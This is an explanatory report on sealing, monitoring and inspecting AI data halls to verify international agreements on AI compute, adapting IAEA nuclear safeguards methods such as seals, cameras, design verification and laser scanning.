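# Sealed data halls: containing and inspecting AI compute at the level of the facility

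## What sealing a data hall means and what it is for

A sealed data hall is a room or building full of AI hardware that an outside party has inspected, closed and kept under watch, so that the party can later tell whether anyone has moved equipment or opened a hidden path for data. The idea comes from research on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. If two rival states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want evidence about what went on in the other's data centers. Much of the research on getting that evidence has focused on the chips and ways to build monitoring into them. Researchers who study sealing ask whether a verifier can watch the room instead.

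Part of the appeal of sealing a data hall is that states have long experience of inspecting buildings and equipment under nuclear arms control agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that some chips, by contrast, are too complicated for anyone to inspect once they have left the factory. But a great deal can happen inside a room without anything passing through its door, so the value of a sealed hall depends on which violation the verifier wants to catch.

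### Inside a data hall

The basic unit of AI compute is the accelerator, a chip, such as a data-center GPU, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Manufacturers put several accelerators in a server and stack the servers in a rack, a cabinet roughly the size of a closet. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, further links join a group of racks into a pod, and a network of switches and optical fiber connects the pods. A data hall is the room or building section that holds these racks along with their power, cooling and network equipment, and a campus has many halls.

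Electricity, coolant, data, people and equipment all cross the walls of a working hall. Cables bring power from a substation, and because the chips turn nearly all of it into heat, pipes or air ducts have to carry that heat out. Optical fiber links the hall to the rest of the campus and to the outside world. Technicians come and go through a few doors, and new racks, spare parts and scrap pass through a loading dock. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* describes a test hall in Ashburn, Virginia, with roaring fans and pipes visible under a glass floor, and a nearby campus where a single building has almost 40 diesel generators. It also reports that some companies refused tours and that server halls are typically off-limits to visitors. Operators already keep strangers out, but they also control the guards and the locks, which is a problem for a verifier.

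As a concrete example, a reference hall has 600 racks, arranged in 75 pods of eight. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, for a total of 43,200. At 130 kW a rack, the hall draws 78 MW, or about 80 MW, so a one-gigawatt campus would hold about 12.5 such halls. At $4 million a rack, the equipment costs about $2.4 billion.

The power and price per rack are working assumptions that change with the hardware. If a denser generation drew 200 kW per rack, the same 600 racks would need 120 MW, and a gigawatt would supply only about eight halls. Prices vary even more. The engineer who guided the Axios reporter put the price of one demonstration rack, with an Nvidia system at the bottom, at about $1 million. At that price, 600 racks would cost $600 million. That rack is a poor guide to the price of one filled with 72 accelerators, but the difference shows why the $2.4 billion figure is only an order-of-magnitude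 estimate.

### The operator, the verifier and the covert adversary

The operator owns and runs the hall. The verifier, which may be another state or an international body, checks that the operator complies. The verifier is concerned with the workload, the computation that the accelerators run. In training, accelerators process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. In inference, they use fixed weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. To steal a model, a thief would have to copy its weights, which are small compared with the machinery that produced them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that a technician could carry in a pocket.

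How strong the watch must be depends on the opponent. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst on both sides. The operator is a government acting together with all of its domestic companies, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the operator's weights, code and data. The assumption that makes the problem tractable is that the operator is a covert adversary: it will cheat only where it expects not to be caught. Cankaya takes the concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, deterrence holds when

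*p* × *C* > *G*.

A verifier facing such an opponent does not need to make every violation physically impossible, because it needs to detect only one of the operator's covert acts. Suppose a violation takes 60 covert acts, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery. The chance that the verifier discovers at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

That calculation holds only if the 60 occasions are independent. Cankaya points out that an operator can test attacks in secret on a replica of the verifier's equipment and use only those that have proved reliable. Such a trick may well work on all 60 occasions, in which case the chance of ever catching it is close to the chance of catching it on a single occasion. Cankaya's answer is to layer several detection methods, so that one trick is not enough.

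Alarms can also be ambiguous, since a broken seal might mean theft or a careless electrician. Deterrence weakens if the operator can always blame an accident, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every fault as a breach. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test for typical false alarms in advance and to agree on escalating steps of investigation that end in a finding of error or malice.

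### Four aims that are easily confused

"Securing a data center" can refer to at least four aims, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

The most modest aim of sealing a data hall is to keep declared chips where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart think states could start on this immediately if they granted access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and partly because many sites could train one model together, which is called distributed training. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute that could contribute to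 such training. In the reference hall, that is about 70 racks, or 12% of the total. A camera at the dock would almost certainly record 70 racks leaving, but an operator could instead remove about 14 accelerators a day for a year and try to pass them off as failed parts.

A separate aim of sealing is to keep out undeclared chips. An operator might smuggle them into a hall despite the inspectors because it has power and cooling that are hard to hide elsewhere. Undeclared chips would also undermine what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run. This works only if the verifier knows the total chip-hours available, which is about a million a day in the reference hall. Secretly adding 1% more accelerators would create nearly 3.8 million unaccounted chip-hours a year.

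Sealing a known hall, however, gives no assurance about hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says the verifier must account for the use of known data centers and, as a separate subgoal, establish that nobody has a hidden one. Evidence for this second subgoal has to come from outside the sealed facility. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

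One aim of sealing a hall is that no information leaves unseen, and even a perfect count of the chips does not help with this. An operator might still copy the weights to an undeclared site, or let the hall take part in a training run spread over several places. Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. Data may leave if the verifier sees it, because a hall that serves customers has to send out answers all day. But the verifier may not understand everything it sees. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator could hide information in the least significant digits of ordinary outputs, which a verifier would normally take for noise.

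The most demanding aim is to ensure that only permitted workloads run. An operator may violate this through computation alone, without moving chips or sending a suspicious message. Wasil and colleagues listed inspections among the methods for detecting unauthorized training, but said inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity. Power readings are a weak substitute for such logs. According to Harack and colleagues, even fine-grained measurements from inside a data center do not yet reliably identify the workload, even when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. Cankaya treats the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation. Sealing a hall only indirectly affects what its chips compute, so a sealed hall can still run a forbidden computation.

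### Where to draw the boundary

A verifier could draw its boundary around each of the reference hall's 43,200 accelerators, each of its 10,800 servers (if each holds four accelerators), each of its 600 racks, or the whole hall. Each step outward leaves fewer objects to guard and more activity unseen. A device next to a single chip could in principle record what that chip does, but somebody would have to build, install and protect tens of thousands of these devices. At the hall's edge, the verifier has a few doors and cables to watch but can't see the traffic among the accelerators. Some models fit on one chip and others run best on a pod of many hundreds, so Harack and colleagues suggest matching the enclosure to the scale of the computation. They consider it impractical to record every exchange between chips inside a pod and more realistic to monitor what enters and leaves the pod or the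 building. A verifier can also combine boundaries. If an operator makes overlapping claims about its chips, pods and building, it has more checks to defeat, and the verifier is less likely to accept a false claim.

### Who proposes what

Researchers in this literature disagree about how much to rely on a locked building while better technology is being developed, but none of them argues that the building is enough on its own.

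Scher and Thiergart rely on physical access most openly. They concede that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, and argue that greater physical access can often substitute for them. This is persuasive for counting chips but less so for checking workloads. To rule out large training runs, they themselves turn to other tools, such as re-running part of the declared work or limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips.

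Harack and colleagues give the building a large role in a wider verification system. They think an operator has "ample tools" for showing that a data center contains particular hardware and no other. Inspectors would work there intensively at first, then return for equipment changes, random checks or challenge inspections (visits that the verifier demands, typically on suspicion). Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors would be used to detect tampering. Harack and colleagues say that this monitoring, done correctly, does not affect the operator's security because the sensors cannot detect the computation itself. Whether that is true depends on which sensors are used and how precise they are. The researchers also note that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a running model, and that time-stamped measurements could reveal the location of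 a military site. Overall, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps (devices that intercept traffic between chips), analog sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A watched hall is not among the six. They treat physical protection as a support, for instance in the tamper-proof server enclosures that they list among the open engineering problems. Their scope is the use of thousands of high-end chips for months, so the reference hall falls well inside it. They also expect the chip-level and device-level layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, so the building matters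 more in the meantime than its absence from the list might suggest.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), a short conference talk, proposes joining the two approaches. Chips can already perform attestation, a cryptographic proof that a device is genuine and runs certain software. Aarne would extend this from single devices to the whole data center and combine it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and verifiable records of who enters. He also sees a commercial case, since customers and regulators would value the same proofs. He stresses that precise standards are lacking, and that without them governments can neither mandate such a system nor write it into an agreement.

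Cankaya states most directly that physical security is a prerequisite for monitoring. In his design, access controls, guards and inspections must ensure that the monitoring devices are wired and installed correctly. Evidence that a workload was permitted comes instead from network taps and later checks on random samples. The verifier would continuously watch things such as the outer perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and any suspicious radio or acoustic emissions. Inspectors would check other things, such as anti-tamper seals, only by sample. Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the reference hall, those ceilings are $240 million and $24 million.

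On balance, the evidence favors Cankaya's division of labor. A tap on a cable is of little use if the operator can run a second cable around it, so even the proposals that focus on chips and devices need someone to verify the room itself. None of these papers reports a trial of a complete system in a working data hall.

### What governments and laboratories have proposed

As of December 2026, no government or AI laboratory is publicly known to have let a foreign verifier seal or continuously watch a data hall, even in a pilot. The closest diplomatic text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by 22 leaders. It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could, among other things, "enable verification", but it does not mention inspecting sites. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight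 of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for such a regime, have agreed to talk, but on narrower subjects. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a bilateral dialogue would meet by November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Trump and Xi agreed in China in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement recorded the agreement. Trump has also said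 he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

AI lab leaders have focused on models rather than buildings. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release, and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a federal agency that could block unsafe models. Examining a model that a company hands over reveals little about what else is running in the company's data halls.

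Export controls come closer to overseeing the facility itself. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that reaches data centers anywhere in the world, announcing it as a step against remote access to American chips (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a license if they know that covered chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other places, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are also expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, so the evidence is largely paperwork. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would instead require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking would help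 keep chips in place without anyone entering the hall. The November rule also abolished an authorization for pre-approved data centers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. Such schemes can include on-site reviews by officials, but an occasional review under one country's export law is far less than continuous monitoring that two rivals have both accepted.

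## Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

States have let outsiders keep watch inside their nuclear plants for about half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, began inspecting research reactors in the early 1960s. By early 1976 it had about 60 camera systems in use, according to Richter's *Containment and Surveillance*. The agency's methods are a well-tested model for watching a data hall between inspections, but it developed them for objects that are large, radioactive and mostly stationary.

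### Measure first, then watch

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy. Inspectors count the items that a state has declared, such as fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), measure some of them and compare the results with the operator's records. The IAEA's equipment manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), describes what each check can detect. Counting reveals missing items. Weighing and radiation measurements, which are accurate to within a few percent, can reveal that part of an item is missing. To detect the removal of small amounts over a long period, inspectors send samples to a laboratory, where the error is typically below 1%.

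Inspectors' measurements can become outdated as soon as the inspectors leave. Containment and surveillance, mostly seals and cameras, keep the measurements usable. If an inspector finds a container and its seal intact, she can rely on the previous measurement instead of opening the container and repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

Seals would save inspectors a lot of time in a data hall. If an inspector needs 30 seconds to read an accelerator's serial number and check it against a list, checking all 43,200 accelerators in the reference hall would take her 360 hours. If she then sealed the doors of all 600 racks, she could check the 600 seals instead on the next visit, which would take ten hours at a minute each.

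Richter cautions that seals and cameras can only indicate that somebody may have diverted material. Inspectors have to measure again to find out whether any is missing. He also notes that the IAEA cannot calculate a probability of detection for facilities where it makes only qualitative measurements or none. Cankaya's condition for deterrence depends on the probability of detection, which has no established value for a sealed door.

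### How the devices work

The IAEA's most familiar seal is a coin-sized metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Before issuing one, staff in Vienna photograph the random scratches and solder smears on its inner surface. An inspector threads the wire through a hasp or lid and snaps the cap shut. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph. Different marks mean that somebody replaced the seal. Even if the marks match, staff have to look for signs that somebody forced the cap or cut and rejoined the wire. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops seals, told Nuclear Engineering International that this judgment is "relatively subjective". She said the materials cost perhaps a dollar a seal, but the examinations occupy about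 two members of staff.

Delay is a bigger drawback for a verifier, because nobody can be sure of a cap seal's condition until it reaches Vienna. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with a seal that inspectors can check on site, according to its annual report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The new seal has a unique pattern etched on its surface. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones at the next visit.

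Inspectors can already check the COBRA seal on site. Its loop is a bundle of plastic optical fibers instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shone into the loop comes out as a pattern of bright and dark points. The inspector photographs this pattern, then photographs it again at the next visit and compares the two images. A different pattern means that somebody has disturbed the loop or swapped the seal, but the images don't show when.

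Electronic seals also record when they are opened. The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second and logs the time, date and duration of any opening. According to the IAEA manual, there is no known way to splice the very thin fiber between pulses. Opening the seal's housing erases the cryptographic keys that prove its identity. An inspector checks whether the keys are still there and whether the log matches the openings the operator declared. An undeclared opening shows that somebody had access at that time, but not what they did.

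The operator's staff can attach these seals themselves, subject to a later check, and the IAEA can read them remotely. Both features would help in a hall where technicians need frequent access. The seals cost up to a few thousand dollars each, compared with about $100 for a COBRA. Still, at an assumed $3,000 each, electronic seals for all 600 racks would cost $1.8 million, far below Cankaya's ideal ceiling of $24 million for the whole retrofit.

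Cameras need protection too, because a forged picture would be worse than none. The IAEA's newer cameras keep the image sensor, electronics and cryptographic keys inside a tamper-indicating core. Installers have to set the field of view to cover the whole area of interest. The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the fastest possible removal of an object, so that at least two pictures show the object and the direction it moved. In practice the intervals range from one second to ten minutes or more (Fournier 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*).

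Reviewers later check that each picture is authentic, use software to find the ones in which something changed, and compare those with the operator's account of its work. A picture that fails the authenticity check suggests that somebody altered the data or the camera. If an authentic picture shows an undeclared movement, inspectors can investigate it. The record becomes inconclusive if the lights go out, so the IAEA has battery-powered backup lamps. Even a perfect picture shows only movement. Fournier notes that the cameras cannot detect radiation, and they also would not show what an accelerator is computing.

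### Scale, reliability and the use of two devices

The IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021, Nuclear Engineering International reports. In June 2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items of equipment of all kinds, which had cost over €259 million. The more detailed counts are older. Fournier gave totals of over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in 2016. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, a web page last updated in 2014, listed 1,250 cameras in 250 facilities, with about 420 of the cameras connected remotely to Vienna.

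This equipment rarely breaks down. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. That figure covers system failures and does not measure how often a skilled opponent could get past a working device. An independent body looks for weaknesses in every sealing system that the IAEA authorizes, but the agency's manual gives no figures for how often the testers succeeded. Without those figures, nobody can say whether a seal on a rack would catch 90% of intrusions or only half. Rivals who planned to rely on seals would need to run such tests themselves. Cankaya's warning about secret testing also applies, since the operator would have hundreds of installed seals to study.

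Where material is hard to measure again, the IAEA often covers a credible diversion path with two devices, which must work independently so that no single failure or form of tampering affects both. For example, it typically pairs COBRA seals with metal caps, and it recently approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. The agency may also measure the material more carefully in the first place. At Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, inspectors cannot check the spent fuel in a storage cask during the annual inspection once the cask is closed. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin et al., 2021) explains that they therefore check the fuel before the cask goes into storage, with an instrument that can detect individual missing rods.

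A second device adds less protection if it shares a weakness with the first, as when two cameras use the same power supply and a blackout could disable both. If each device misses one intrusion in ten and their failures are independent, the pair will miss one in a hundred. But if 5% of intrusions exploit a shared weakness, the pair will miss at least one in twenty, however good each device is otherwise.

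### Rebuilding a lost record

The tsunami of March 2011 caused that kind of common failure at Fukushima. The IAEA's cameras lost power, and radiation and damage kept inspectors away from the seals on the reactor cores. The agency lost continuity of knowledge for the entire site, which held 14,633 fuel assemblies. For each facility, the agency opened an "anomaly", a formal finding that unusual conditions prevent it from drawing conclusions. It relied on satellite images and open sources until inspectors could return.

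The inspectors returned that October and placed new cameras and seals in the least damaged buildings, which held about 70% of the assemblies. The new record did not cover the seven-month gap, so they still had to remeasure the fuel. They finished measuring the fuel in these buildings within four years of the accident, as cranes and fuel-handling machines came back into service.

The storage ponds of the four damaged reactors took longer because the operator, TEPCO, first had to build new lifting equipment. Deposits had also covered the serial numbers of some unused fuel assemblies. Inspectors could confirm that these assemblies contained uranium-235 but could not identify each one until TEPCO found a way to clean them. By 2021 the IAEA had re-verified more than 80% of the site's assemblies.

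The remaining fuel was in two of the ponds and in three melted cores. The cores held the equivalent of about 10% of the site's assemblies, but the melted fuel could no longer be counted item by item. For this material, the IAEA had to rely on evidence that nobody was removing it. It put cameras and radiation detectors on a hillside facing the reactors, added cameras along new removal routes and made short-notice visits. Murray and colleagues credit much of the progress to close cooperation from Japan's government and TEPCO.

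In Iran the IAEA has faced both war and a government that restricts its access. Since February 2021, inspectors have been unable to enter the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew all its inspectors. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's Director General told its board (IAEA, 2025). The day after that statement, Iran declared an agreement on inspection procedures terminated, and further attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again.

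The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June 4, reports that, of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, inspectors had recently had access only to those at the Bushehr power plant. The agency estimated that in mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. A year later it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the country's enriched uranium. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this material, but they could not show whether the uranium was still inside.

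To rebuild the record, the agency asked Iran for updated design information for the damaged sites and a special report on its enriched uranium (IAEA 2026). Inspectors would then need access to verify both. If Iran presented the uranium, they could measure it and compare the total with the 2025 estimate. Centrifuges would be harder to account for because the agency has no current inventory of them. Even a careful count of the machines Iran showed inspectors would not establish how many others it had built.

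A data hall could lose its record in both ways. Inspectors could repair a gap in the hardware record by rereading all 43,200 serial numbers, if the verifier had a complete list and the operator let it back in. But a recount would not show whether some accelerators had been elsewhere during the gap, what the chips had computed or what data had left the building. Inspectors can still measure uranium after a gap in monitoring, whereas an unrecorded computation may leave nothing to inspect.

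The parties should therefore agree beforehand on how to treat a gap. A cautious rule would count all computing time during the gap as unaccounted for. A short outage would then use up a little of the operator's allowance, while a long one would require a new baseline and an explanation.

### A vault, a reactor and a working hall

How well this method would suit a data hall depends mostly on how much activity there is inside. According to the IAEA manual, cameras are most effective in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of material. In a vault that nobody enters, any movement deserves attention. If moving an object requires a crane, the camera can also take pictures less often, and one every ten minutes is only 144 a day. The agency has installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries. These detect anything that enters a defined storage area and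 can replace seals on individual casks.

A room of switched-off accelerators would be fairly similar to this vault. If states agreed to idle some of their chips, technicians would have little reason to enter the room, so almost any entry would stand out. But the camera would need to take pictures more often than in a cask store, because a person can carry an accelerator by hand.

A reactor during refueling is a harder case. The work can take weeks, and a core may hold more than 500 assemblies. The operator has to open the core to reach them, so a seal is useless until the work is over. Meanwhile, cameras and radiation detectors record what happens. This works despite the amount of activity because spent fuel is heavy, travels along known routes and gives off radiation. If a detector's reading jumps, an inspector can check the pictures from that moment to find the cause.

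A working data hall may be just as busy, but its equipment has no such signature. A technician walking down an aisle with a server could be repairing it, replacing it with a different model or stealing it. If the quickest removal takes two minutes, each camera would need to take at least one picture a minute, and 40 cameras would produce 57,600 pictures a day. Richter reports that recording only scenes that change can cut the volume by a factor of up to 20, depending on how busy the room is. He describes an early film scanner that copied every changed scene to a disc, which frequently filled up in active areas and stopped the review.

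Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The IAEA has approved deep-learning software for reviewing pictures at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and says that it saves inspectors substantial time. Such software might be trained to recognize an open rack or a person carrying a server, but it could not determine from the picture alone whether the server was the one on the repair order.

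The practical answer is to make as much of the hall as possible like the vault. If 590 of the 600 racks stay sealed on a given day, reviewers can concentrate on the other ten and on the doors. Every repair would still require breaking a seal, and the verifier would then have to recheck that rack's contents.

### What to seal in a data hall

The table below extends nuclear practice to the reference hall.

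| Closure | Suitable device | What an intact seal supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused doors and emergency exits | Electronic seal with a log | Nobody used the door | Movement through the working doors |
| Floor hatches and ceiling panels | Metal cap or field-verifiable seal | Nobody lifted the panel | Holes cut elsewhere |
| Cable ducts and junction boxes | Fiber loop, with seals on access points | Nobody opened the route at those points | What the declared cables carry |
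| Rack doors and cages | Electronic seal where repairs are frequent, COBRA elsewhere | The last hardware count still holds | What the accelerators compute |
| The verifier's cameras, sensors and cabinets | Tamper-indicating housing with its own seal | Nobody opened the device | Interference with the scene or signal outside it |

Emergency exits have to open in a fire, so the verifier can log their use but cannot prevent it. The same limit applies to every item in the table, since seals provide no physical protection. To stop an intruder, the verifier needs guards, locks or a quick response.

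The material around a seal matters as much as the seal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training presentation, describes container verification as a complex problem that still gets too little attention, partly because the facility chooses the containers and the inspectors do not own them. Server racks, for example, have thin side panels and ventilated doors, and a seal on the front won't reveal entry if a technician can unscrew the back. The verifier might supply its own cages or insist on a design with no removable panel outside the sealed area. Ceilings, walls and floors need similar attention, which is one reason to also scan the building.

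Cables raise the same problem over a longer distance. According to the Sandia presentation, inspectors protect some data lines with metal conduit, which they check by eye, and a better method is needed. The IAEA's electronic seal supports a fiber loop more than a kilometer long, so one loop could run along a cable route or through several cage doors. But an alarm on a shared loop would not show which door triggered it, and every repair behind one door would interrupt the protection of the others. Separate seals would provide more information. Up to 32 seals can share one connection, so 600 racks with one seal each would need 19 connections.

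Sandia researchers have also built a prototype seal that turns dark brown where somebody damages it. The change is easy to see within 24 hours, and they say it is irreversible. A camera with a view of the seals might detect it from across the room without an inspector present. The seal is not yet a commercial product.

### Who should hold the pictures

The IAEA generally does not give individual states detailed information from its equipment. It makes exceptions case by case, with approval from the head of its safeguards department, and only if sharing does not compromise its ability to reach independent conclusions. An international inspectorate for data halls could adopt the same rule. The rule would be less reassuring if the verifier were a rival government that wants the operator's secrets, as Cankaya assumes.

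Cameras inside the hall could capture the layout of the racks, the cabling between them, equipment labels, screens and the faces of staff. The verifier can avoid some but not all of this by aiming the cameras at doors and closed cages. Richter notes that remote access to monitoring equipment always carries some risk of unauthorized entry, and that nuclear operators who have negotiated a delay in transmission may worry that somebody will change the delay setting.

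Joint custody of the camera pictures looks better than leaving them with one party, because the operator could delete unfavorable ones and the verifier would gain a detailed record of a sensitive site. Each camera would encrypt its pictures and store them in an on-site cabinet sealed by both parties. The verifier would receive only a short cryptographic fingerprint of each encrypted picture and a signal that the camera was working. The fingerprint would not reveal the scene, but it would let the verifier detect whether the operator had later altered or deleted a picture. If a seal log contained something unexplained, staff from both sides would unlock the pictures from the relevant minutes, view them together on site and leave without copies.

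Existing cameras offer some of what this requires. The IAEA's newer model authenticates and encrypts its pictures, and according to Sandia National Laboratories it has four channels, so that different parties can each exclusively own a set of data. But joint custody gives the operator a veto, because it can refuse to unlock the cabinet when the pictures matter most. The two sides could give a spare key to a neutral party, although a host government could still bar that party from the site. The agreement would therefore have to treat a refusal as a gap in the record, with the same consequences as switching off the cameras.

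## Checking that the hall was built as declared

Seals and cameras protect only the openings the verifier knows about. If the reference hall has a cable duct missing from the drawings, data can leave through it while every declared door stays sealed. The verifier therefore has to learn how the operator built the hall before deciding where to put its devices. Nuclear inspectors call this work design information verification.

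### From the questionnaire to repeat visits

The process starts before construction. Most states under nuclear safeguards have agreed to put all their nuclear material under inspection. According to the IAEA's guidance for designers of fuel fabrication plants, these states must send the agency preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. They submit it on a standard form, the design information questionnaire, and update their answers as the design becomes more detailed and whenever the facility changes.

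IAEA staff first examine the answers on paper and plan how to safeguard that particular facility. Inspectors then visit the construction site and photograph the work. On later visits they walk through the building with detailed plans, looking for features that the drawings omit. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists what inspectors check, including the building's outer dimensions, the main equipment and the routes that material takes. They also have to confirm that there is no undeclared space in basements or pipe trenches. As of 2009, they did most of this by eye, with tape measures and blueprints.

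The results become the reference for later visits. Inspectors typically recheck the design once a year, when they count the nuclear material, and may return sooner if the operator modifies the plant. Most modifications are innocent, and Bean and colleagues say inspectors need better ways to pick out the few that matter.

For a data hall, the questionnaire would ask for a floor plan with the position of every rack, the routes of data cables and coolant pipes, and the cooling capacity. It would also ask for an electrical one-line diagram, a simplified drawing that traces power from the incoming supply through the transformers to the racks.

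The verifier can check these documents against each other. The reference hall's racks draw 78 MW, so the operator would need to explain any electrical or cooling capacity beyond that. The explanation is usually innocent, because operators install spare equipment in case something fails. But a hall with five 20 MW transformers, one of them a spare, could supply 100 MW. The extra 22 MW could power 169 more racks, so the verifier cannot rule out a hidden room from the drawings alone.

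### Laser scanning at Onkalo

A laser scanner records a space in far more detail than a tape measure. European Commission and IAEA staff have used scanners since 2014 at Onkalo, a network of tunnels in Finland for the permanent disposal of spent nuclear fuel. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. After each new tunnel section is excavated, the team scans it with a high-precision scanner that stays in one place during each scan, then adds the result to a three-dimensional reference model of the tunnels. To recheck a section later, inspectors scan it with a faster mobile scanner and compare the new scan with the model.

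The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the scanning system. Its project leader told Euronews (*Nuclear inspection 3D scanner for easier checks at underground site*, 2018) that the mobile version maps a tunnel in real time, works out its own location without GPS and immediately shows any differences from the reference model.

Jung, Lebrun and colleagues explain in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* how an earlier, stationary version detects changes. Some objects hide others, so inspectors scan from several positions and merge the results. At the next visit they can use different positions, or even a different scanner. Software calculates how far each surface has moved and highlights any change above a threshold the inspector sets. The inspector then has to find out what caused it.

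Stationary scanners are very accurate. Jung and colleagues report millimeter accuracy from a few minutes of scanning. The nuclear waste company SKB achieved accuracy better than 5 mm in a Swedish rock tunnel, but it had to wash the walls and roof first, and it also surveyed the tunnel carefully to fix the scan's position. Confined spaces are harder to measure. Savunen, Carrea and colleagues found it challenging to measure a hole 7.8 m deep and 1.75 m wide at Onkalo (*Measurement and monitoring of geological repository boreholes*).

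Mobile scanners can also accumulate small errors along their route because they estimate their own position as they move. *Drift analysis and sectional post-processing of indoor simultaneous localization and mapping* (Keitaanniemi, Rönnholm and colleagues, 2023) examines this drift and a way to correct it section by section. Uncorrected drift can make a wall seem to have moved when it has not. If a scan has drifted by 10 cm, an inspector who flags every change above 5 cm will get many false alarms. Raising the threshold to 20 cm would remove them, but the inspector might miss a new cable duct.

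The contents of a working data hall change more often than a rock tunnel does, so the verifier could keep two models. One would show the walls, floor, ceiling and openings, where any change would need an explanation. The other would show the racks, and the verifier would update it after each approved replacement. The verifier would also need people who can use the equipment. In 2009, Bean and colleagues estimated that the IAEA had about 250 inspectors and had trained 40 on its laser scanner, perhaps 30 of whom still worked there.

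### Inspecting before the walls close

A scan records only visible surfaces, and a pipe may already be inside a wall by the time inspectors arrive. The IAEA faced this problem at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Much of its equipment sits in cells, shielded rooms that become contaminated once the plant is running. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that inspectors could not verify every relevant feature, so they ranked the features and checked all of the most important ones and a small random share of the least important.

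The inspectors' biggest challenge was making sure that nobody changed a feature after they had checked it. They rechecked a random selection of cells just before builders closed them permanently, and they traced and documented the critical pipe runs. The IAEA's project office also asked the Joint Research Centre for a laser scanner that could record verified features and later show whether they had changed. In 2010 the scanner still needed modification before inspectors could take it back into the contaminated areas.

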